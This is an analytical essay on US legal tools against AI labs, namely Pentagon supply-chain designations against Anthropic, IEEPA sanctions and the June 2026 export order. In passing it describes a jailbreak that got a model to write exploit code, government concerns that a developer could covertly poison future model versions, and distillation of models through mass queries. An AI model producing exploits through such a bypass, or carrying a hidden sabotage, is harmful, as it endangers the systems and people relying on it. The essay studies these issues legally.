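| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, with 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
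| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |

A company has 60 days from the notice to challenge a section 4713 exclusion (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Both laws control what the government buys and what its contractors put into the systems they supply. Neither law requires the excluded company to do anything or restricts its other business. An aircraft maker could not build Claude into a targeting system for the Pentagon, but it could still use Claude to write advertisements. Amodei read the official letter the same way, telling customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Section 3252 also does not let the defense secretary stop sales to other agencies.

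Trump and Hegseth had announced much broader measures. Trump's ban covered agencies that have nothing to do with national security, and several obeyed within hours. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done far more damage, because Amazon and Google provide much of Anthropic's computing power and both have contracts with the military. If they had taken his post literally, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models. A boycott of this kind could therefore have the same effect as an order to stop, without any statute authorizing such an order.

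Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed the boycott, and asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. But he never withdrew it, and several law firms warned military contractors that they might want to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

### The California case

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 over the section 3252 designation and the two social media posts. On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the government from carrying out any of them. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude," according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), and the injunction left it free to do so. The ruling came 17 days after the suit and 27 days after the posts, which is quick for litigation but slow compared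 with the agencies' response, since they had dropped Claude the afternoon the posts appeared.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial.

The first was retaliation for speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found evidence of a retaliatory motive in officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance," and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same response by itself. Lin disagreed, because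 the limits were two years old and officials had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The second claim concerned due process. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company why or letting it respond. Lin held that only real urgency could excuse this, and that the government had not shown any.

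A chance to respond could have made a difference, because Michael's justification contained a basic technical mistake. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers eventually dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

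On the administrative-law claims, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open contract dispute. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. The Pentagon's rules also required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead. Lin concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. She also found that nine agencies had acted unlawfully when they ordered their staff to stop using Claude.

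Anthropic lost one claim that might matter to another lab. It argued, citing the 1952 steel case, that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this partly because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. Another company could argue the point more fully, but it would still be difficult, because telling agencies what not to buy is much less intrusive than taking over a private mill.

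Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, one of the Pentagon's supporters, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

### The Washington case

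The challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit. Charlie Bullock told Breaking Defense (2026) in March that some lawyers thought Lin's injunction did not affect that designation, which would leave Anthropic in much the same position as before the injunction.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, but agreed to move quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

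The court ruled for the government by 2 to 1 on September 25, almost seven months after the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even for good reasons. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off remotely, but Katsas still saw a risk because the company shapes the behavior of every new version through training and the military cannot keep using an old version forever.

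Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth had considered the company's response before refusing on June 3 to change his mind. The majority found this process sufficient because the Pentagon had needed to act fast. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

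Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the statute covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the words around it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems to fit the facts better, since Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and only in a contract. The majority's reading also has few obvious bounds. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could plausibly call almost any lab a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the decision leaves contractors with more uncertainty. But the majority was right that Anthropic controls what goes into future versions,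 and testing a model before use may not find everything its developer put in it.

The two courts disagree less about the statutes than about the Constitution. Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower section 3252. But the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events about why officials had acted and whether they had been too rushed to give notice. Lin's ruling set aside one designation and stopped agencies from enforcing the wider ban, but the other designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

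On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reported. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse noted that the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

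### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and also as a risk to it. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory," as quoted in Birchtree's *Anthropic does the bare minimum, but these days that's impressive* (2026). Lin agreed and treated the Defense Production Act threat as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She also pointed out that in April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

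The two positions can be consistent. A customer who depends on a supplier has more reason to worry about the supplier's reliability. Lawfare, which considered the designation unlawful, accepted that relying on Claude raised some real concerns of this kind. If the risk is only that Anthropic might withhold something the military needs, forcing the company to deliver and replacing it are both sensible responses.

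They are much harder to reconcile if the risk is sabotage. An official who believed a company might poison its model would not want to force that company to supply or retrain it. The contradiction therefore weakened the government's case under section 3252, which requires an adversary, but mattered much less under section 4713 once the D.C. Circuit decided that motive was irrelevant.

If officials labeled the example lab a security risk and later, in an emergency, ordered it to run its best model for the Pentagon, its lawyers would cite that label and ask why the military wanted a model from a company it had said it could not trust. An administration that expected to need a lab's services would be wise to avoid the label.

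### Free speech and orders to change a model

The ban on retaliation does little for a lab that has only refused a government demand. Both courts treated Anthropic's public advocacy as protected speech, but they differed over whether that advocacy or the rejected contract term had caused the punishment. Hegseth's post badly hurt the government's case in California. The example lab would therefore have a stronger claim if officials had publicly attacked its opinions, and a weak one if they had sent a letter that mentioned only its refusal.

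A government order to retrain a model would raise a different First Amendment question, because the lab could argue that the order compelled it to speak. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that social media companies engage in expression when they decide which posts to show and how to arrange them. A lab makes comparable choices when it trains a model to discuss some subjects and decline others.

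The government would rely on *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools kept military recruiters out, and the schools said this forced them to endorse a policy they opposed. The Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that the law regulated what the schools did, not what they said, and that Congress could have required them to admit the recruiters directly. Giving the military access to a model looks much like giving recruiters access to a campus. A model's output also may not be its developer's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves content decisions to an AI tool.

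Whether the government could constitutionally order a lab to retrain a model would probably depend on what it wanted to change. An order to make a model praise the President would almost certainly be unconstitutional. An order to stop it from refusing to identify military targets is more like a demand that a machine perform a function, and the government would have a good chance of defending it. Lin did not have to decide this question, because the two limits were in a contract and nobody had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude. She also left open the company's broader argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint.

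### Lost business as leverage

Anthropic told the court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and cost it between half and all of its revenue from military contractors and related clients. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and the March injunction prevented most of the damage before anyone could measure it.

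Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. The pressure may have had more effect on the rest of the industry, although OpenAI and xAI might have accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway. Companies that refuse such terms in the future will also know that the D.C. Circuit has approved this kind of exclusion.

This kind of leverage would be weak against the example lab. Its best model has no customers, so losing federal contracts would hurt only its sales of weaker models. The lost revenue would mainly reduce its computing budget, and investors who believed in its lead might well cover the difference. Excluding the lab from military procurement also would not stop its training, deliver its weights or keep its methods secret, and it would deprive the government of the lab's services. A boycott that reached the cloud provider would be far more effective, but the government has conceded that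 it had no legal basis for the one Hegseth announced.

Anthropic never received a compulsory order, so the dispute did not show how it would have responded to one. Amodei risked losing contracts by refusing the Pentagon's terms, whereas managers who willfully refuse a rated order under the Defense Production Act can go to prison. Trump's demand for help during the six-month phase-out came closer to compulsion, but Amodei had already offered that help. No judge has therefore ruled on whether the government can use the act to make a company remove a usage limit, retrain a model or hand over its weights.

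The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April to suspend the designation is probably the best guide to how judges would treat such an order in an emergency. The court acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but let the government proceed because the country was at war and Anthropic stood to lose only money. A lab ordered to hand over its weights could contest the second reason, because no later payment or ruling could restore what it lost.

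## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Hegseth had no legal basis for telling other companies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the main source of American economic sanctions, lets a President give that kind of order, but only about property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Most of what gives an American AI lab its lead probably doesn't qualify. Where the act does apply, an order can take effect within hours, and the penalties are severe enough that banks and suppliers usually obey before questioning it.

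### From a foreign threat to an order

To use the Act, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The President may use the Act's powers only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. Dozens of these emergencies were still in force in early 2026, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, but that emergency would not justify an order to an AI lab.

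To use the Act against a lab, officials would have to identify a foreign threat. The lab's lead over its American competitors would not qualify, but the risk that Chinese hackers will steal its weights probably would, because courts have almost never questioned a President's declaration of an emergency.

The President can then use the powers in section 1702 of Title 50, which include the power to investigate, regulate, "direct and compel," nullify or prohibit almost any use or transfer of property, and to block property during an investigation. All these powers apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest."

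The President can also demand records under oath. He must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using these powers, report to it immediately, and report again every six months. If the lab sues, the government can show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the lab's lawyers.

Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud provider that kept serving a lab under a forbidden $10 billion contract could therefore owe $20 billion. Few cloud providers would take that risk on a customer's behalf, especially since nobody could sue them for obeying an order in good faith, even if it later turned out to be unlawful.

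### Freezing property and taking it

Blocking property means freezing it. The owner keeps the title but cannot use or sell the property without a license from the Treasury Department.

The President can take title to property under the Act only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals. The property must also belong to a foreign person, organization or country that the President determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Congress added this power in October 2001. On March 20, 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, President George W. Bush used it to give the Treasury title to the Iraqi government's frozen funds.

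The example lab is American, so the President could not confiscate its property under the Act's confiscation clause, even during a war. If a foreign investor had helped to attack the United States, the government could take that investor's shares in the lab.

Government lawyers might also argue that the power to "direct and compel" a "transfer" lets the President order the lab to deliver a copy of the weights. In the 1981 hostage settlement, the President ordered banks to send frozen Iranian assets where the government directed, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. But the United States did not become the owner of those assets. If the President could compel anyone to transfer property to the government, Congress would have had little reason to write a separate confiscation clause with strict conditions. Officials could reply that copying the weights confiscates nothing, because the lab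 keeps the original. They would still have to show that a foreigner had an interest in the weights.

Presidents have much more power in wartime, under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Judge Anthony Scirica explained in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) that this older law once applied in peacetime emergencies too, and that Presidents tended to leave emergencies in place long after the danger had passed. In 1977 Congress confined it to wartime and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies, with fewer powers and more supervision by Congress. The wartime version in the U.S. Code provides that the property of any foreign country or national "shall vest," which means the government can become its owner even if that country or national has not attacked anyone.

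The government used that power in 1942 on General Aniline and Film, an American maker of dyes and photographic film. Most of the stock belonged to a Swiss holding company that the government considered a front for the German chemical company I.G. Farben. By taking the shares, the government got control of the factories, laboratories and patents without seizing them one by one. It kept control for 23 years, while the Swiss company sued and eventually settled, and then sold its stock in 1965 for about $329 million.

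The government could gain control of an AI lab by seizing foreign-owned shares only in wartime, and only if foreigners held enough of the voting stock. Seizing every foreign investor's shares in Anthropic would not give the government control of the board.

### Whether foreigners have an interest in what the lab owns

The example lab's foreign shareholders own shares in the company, not its computers or model weights. The Supreme Court relied on that distinction in a 2003 case about whether Israel's indirect stake in some chemical companies made them part of the Israeli state. The President could therefore freeze a foreign investor's shares without affecting the lab's work. Treasury treats a whole company as blocked if people on its sanctions list own at least half of it, but the example lab has no such owners.

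The government would answer that "any interest" is broader than ownership. In 2002 a federal appeals court let Treasury freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois. The court rejected the charity's argument that its property was American, holding that the test is who benefits from property rather than who holds legal title. Another appeals court had taken a narrower view in 1992. An Iraqi buyer had arranged a bank's guarantee of payment to an American machine maker, and the government tried to freeze the money after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The court held that the money belonged to the machine maker and that Iraq had no interest in it.

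The ruling on the charity gives the government an argument, because foreign shareholders benefit from a lab's success. But nearly every large American company has some foreign shareholders. If their hope of profit were enough to bring a company under IEEPA, the President could use the law to run most of the American economy, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

Officials could look for other foreign links:

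- Customers. Treasury's definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever," so the President could cut off the lab's foreign customers. That would only reduce its revenue.
- Staff. Foreign employees have an interest in their salaries and stock options. The code they write normally belongs to the lab.
- Lenders. A foreign fund that had lent the lab money, with the weights or chips as collateral, would have a real interest in them. This is probably the government's best argument if such a loan exists.
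- Thieves. A foreign spy who steals a copy of the weights does not acquire a legal interest in the original. Since 2014 Congress has let the President block the property of people who spy on American companies over computer networks, but this provision is aimed at the spies, not their victims.

The threat of theft could therefore justify declaring an emergency, but it would not make the lab's own property foreign.

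### Software as property

The most relevant recent ruling on software concerns Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, with Judge Don Willett writing the opinion.

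The programs at issue were unusual because nobody could control them. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a ceremony that permanently removed the developers' ability to change or withdraw the code. Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep others out. Since nobody could stop anyone else from using this code, he concluded that it was not property and that Treasury could not block it.

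This reasoning would not protect the example lab, because the lab controls who may use its unreleased weights. It would be more useful to a developer that had already published a model's weights for anyone to download, although somebody still owns each computer that holds a copy.

The lab might get more help from how the court treated Treasury's definitions. Willett applied a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges must interpret a statute without deferring to the agency that administers it. Treasury also defines "interest" very broadly. The court did not decide whether any foreigner had an interest in the Tornado Cash code, but a lab could ask the next court to interpret that word without deferring to Treasury.

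### Cutting off chips and computing power

The President could make it harder for the lab to buy new chips by prohibiting imports for its use, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. But chips that an American cloud provider has already bought and installed are American property, unless a foreign lender has a claim on them, and the provider's contract with the lab is between two American companies. An import ban would therefore slow the lab's growth but not stop the training run already under way.

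Treasury could do more damage by adding the lab to its list of blocked persons. Banks would freeze the lab's accounts and its cloud provider would probably suspend service the same day, without waiting to learn whether a foreign country or national had an interest in the lab's property. This would effectively order the lab to stop work without sending anyone there. Treasury mostly lists foreigners, but it has also frozen the assets of several US-based charities on suspicion of supporting terrorism.

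The lab could cite some good precedents from the charities' lawsuits. In 2012 the federal appeals court covering California held that Treasury had violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures by freezing an Oregon charity's assets without a warrant, and that it should have told the charity more about its reasons. The government would argue that an AI emergency left no time for a warrant, and a judge might accept that for the first few days. After that, the government would have to show that there was a foreign interest in the lab's property and that the order was not an attempt to regulate an American company through sanctions law.

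### The TikTok bans of 2020

The closest the government has come to using IEEPA to cut off a technology company's computing was in 2020, against TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users. Its parent company, ByteDance, was Chinese, so the foreign interest was clear. President Trump said that the Chinese government might use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then listed five bans that together would have removed TikTok from app stores, cut it off from American hosting and network services, and kept its code out of other software.

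Judges blocked all five bans, relying mainly on two exceptions in the act. The President may not regulate, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials." Congress added the exception for informational materials in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exception to any format, including CD-ROMs.

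In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on September 27, 2020, hours before it was to begin. The government had argued that the ban affected only dealings between businesses. Nichols answered that its purpose was to reduce the number of American users, eventually to zero, and that it therefore at least indirectly regulated the films, photographs and news those users shared with people abroad.

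On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five bans in a separate lawsuit by TikTok users. She looked mainly at the bans' effect on communication. *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) called her order extraordinary because it stopped a President from using emergency national security powers.

Nichols blocked the remaining four bans in December, this time looking at the government's goals. In that second opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), he reasoned that the government might be allowed to close the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs along with its copies, because its target would be the drugs. But it could not cut off the paper's ink suppliers or internet hosting to stop Russian propaganda, because the target would be information. In the TikTok case, officials had written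 that they wanted to stop propaganda and the flow of text, images and video to China.

Nichols also faulted the Commerce Secretary for not considering the obvious alternative of waiting to see whether ByteDance sold the app. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring a sale or a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

An order against the example lab's cloud provider would have a better chance on this point than the TikTok bans did. If officials wrote that the order was meant to stop a dangerous training run, its target would be an activity inside a data center, not information crossing the border. The order would be vulnerable if they wrote that the model's answers might teach foreigners to build weapons. Beetlestone's approach would also protect the lab better if the same data centers served millions of foreign users. Officials could reduce that legal risk to the order by cutting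 off only the computers used for training.

### Whether weights and answers are informational materials

Congress exempted information from the act "regardless of format." A model's weights are a file of numbers, so a lab that wanted to send them abroad could argue that they are information, just as a film on a disk is.

Ali Amirnazmi's case supports the opposite conclusion. Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer, sold planning software to Iran's state petrochemical company, starting with a $64,000 subscription in 1997. The program contained a database, but customers could also change its inputs to see what a new chemical plant would cost under different conditions. A jury convicted him of violating sanctions, among other crimes, and he received a four-year prison sentence.

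On appeal, Amirnazmi argued that the software was exempt as informational material. *Court upholds Iranian trade sanctions* (2011), a blog post on the ruling, explains that the court disagreed because the software was a "dynamic" tool that made projections from whatever the customer entered. The court also upheld a Treasury rule that the exemption does not cover material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal.

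A model's answers do not fit that rule well, because the model writes them only after a customer asks. The weights are complete before anyone buys them, but like Amirnazmi's software they are useful mainly for producing something new. Under this precedent, the government would probably win on both the answers and the weights, but it could lose. The court in Amirnazmi's case accepted Treasury's rule as a permissible reading of the law, and courts now have to find the best reading themselves. Nichols had already criticized the rule in 2020 for overlooking indirect attempts to control information. An answer that a user in France reads on a screen also closely resembles a news article, which Congress clearly meant to protect.

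The exemption does not cover exports controlled under certain parts of an older export law. Congress repealed that law in 2018 but left the reference to it in IEEPA, so it is unclear how a judge would apply the exemption to weights that need an export license. Presidents had already used IEEPA to keep the export rules in force after the older law expired, as the Ninth Circuit recounted in *USA v. Yi-Chi Shih* (2023).

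The exemption for informational material is a serious obstacle to demanding that the lab keep its methods secret. A finished research paper plainly qualifies, so the President could not use IEEPA to stop the lab from publishing it abroad. The act does not cover publication to American readers unless a foreigner has an interest in the work.

### The tariff ruling and major questions

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* matters for any ambitious use of IEEPA, although it did not interpret any of these exceptions. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every country. His lawyers relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled against him 6 to 3.

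Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. All six justices in the majority agreed that to "regulate" something ordinarily means to control it by rules, not to tax it. The government could not name any other statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also lists nine verbs, none of which concerns raising revenue. Roberts wrote that if "regulate" meant as much as the government claimed, the other eight would be redundant.

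Only three of the six, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for a power this great. The Court had used it to block a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans. Roberts noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost 50 years, and he refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine.

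Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer. Gorsuch replied that their reasoning closely resembled the doctrine, since they also considered how unusual the power was and whether Congress would have granted it. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

Taking over an AI lab under IEEPA would raise the same doubts. No President has used the act to take over an American technology company. Anthropic's value at the end of its first trading day was about four times the student debt in the loan case. Roberts described the nine verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." A lab whose unreleased model does research inside an American data center is hard to fit into either group.

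The government would have an advantage that it lacked in the tariff case, because the act never mentions tariffs but plainly lets the President block and prohibit dealings in property. Presidents have used those powers for decades, and the Court did not question them. A freeze that did not change the lab's ownership would therefore be easier to defend than an order to hand over the weights or work for the Pentagon. The lab's best argument against a freeze would be that no foreign party has an interest in its property. The tariff ruling did not address what counts as a foreign interest.

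The ruling also leaves unclear how strictly the Court would review a security measure. Roberts said the major questions doctrine applies to tariffs even though they affect foreign relations, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He did not say whether it applies to powers the President shares with Congress. The three dissenters, who would give the President more room in foreign affairs, might hesitate to treat an American company's research as a foreign affair. But evidence that a foreign army was about to get the model's weights could change several justices' votes.

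Even a lab with a winning case might have to wait for relief. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that both rulings were on hold until the Supreme Court's decision, so importers kept paying for almost nine months. In the TikTok cases, judges blocked the bans before they took effect. Nichols relied partly on evidence that the app was gaining 424,000 American users a day and would not get them back after even a brief shutdown. A frozen lab would similarly argue that it could not regain its lead.

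## Export controls and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Sanctions law depends on a foreign interest in property, while export law applies when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, which happens every day at a lab with foreign customers and staff. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, and the company withdrew both from everyone, including Americans. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, calls what followed a "de facto AI model licensing system." The order was very effective against a public release, but such an order would do much less to a lab that does not release its best model.

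### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released the two models, both versions of one underlying model, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that used it for cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

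At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to it. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties," according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

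The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later ran the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

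The models came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter, and to their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because officials could choose who used it. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

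By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The June 30 letter lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

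Much of the record is still secret. The June 12 letter is public because Bloomberg obtained and published a copy. The specific terms of Anthropic's commitments were still undisclosed in mid-July. That month, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, whether the bureau had done its own analysis of the models. He said only that another part of the department handles such assessments. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already asked for the technical evaluations and the standard Commerce would apply to other labs, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

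### How export law reaches a company at home

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The act covers four kinds of transaction:

- Export: sending or taking an item out of the United States.
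- Re-export: sending it from one foreign country to another.
- In-country transfer: changing who uses it, or for what purpose, within one foreign country.
- Deemed export: releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

The bureau normally publishes a list of items and the countries for which they need a license. It can also write privately to a single company to impose an immediate license requirement. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The bureau has for years used these letters to restrict chip sales to China. One in April 2025 covered Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*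 (2026) notes that such letters usually name particular customers abroad, and calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, Section 744.22 of the regulations, allows Commerce to send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The letter to Anthropic covered foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians in Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using this provision worldwide. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account under a Canadian name, which is a real problem for any rule that depends on users' nationality.

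The other provision, section 4817 of Title 50, concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including a letter to one company. However, Congress wrote it for technologies that several agencies have jointly identified after public notice and comment, and it carries over the informational-materials exemption from sanctions law. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later testified that there was no interagency review and that none was necessary. He may be right about an ordinary letter on military end users, but his position is harder to defend for a letter that relies on section 4817.

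A lab that wanted to challenge such a letter would have fewer arguments than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Congress exempted the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review whether an agency gave adequate reasons and followed proper steps. A judge can still decide whether Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Anthropic could have argued retaliation again, since Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But disobeying the order while a court considered the case would have risked criminal prosecution, and willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

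Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court ruled on the order.

### Whether using a model is an export

The hardest legal question about the June order is whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto asks its model a question. The model stays on a server, usually in the United States, and only text crosses the border.

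The bureau's earlier positions favor the lab. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as a service, which it does not control unless the user also receives the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives evidently also thought existing controls did not cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access, but the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. A court could reasonably question whether Commerce already had the power, since the bill would then have been unnecessary.

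Deemed exports raise the same difficulty inside the United States, because they require a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under a 2016 rule, a release must actually reveal the technology, so potential access does not count. A customer who chats with Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its code.

Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on its answers. If enough conversations can reproduce much of what a model can do, access does reveal something about the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of copying its models this way. The essay's answer is an analogy with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude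 object code from the deemed-export rule. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation may be much cheaper than reconstructing a large program.

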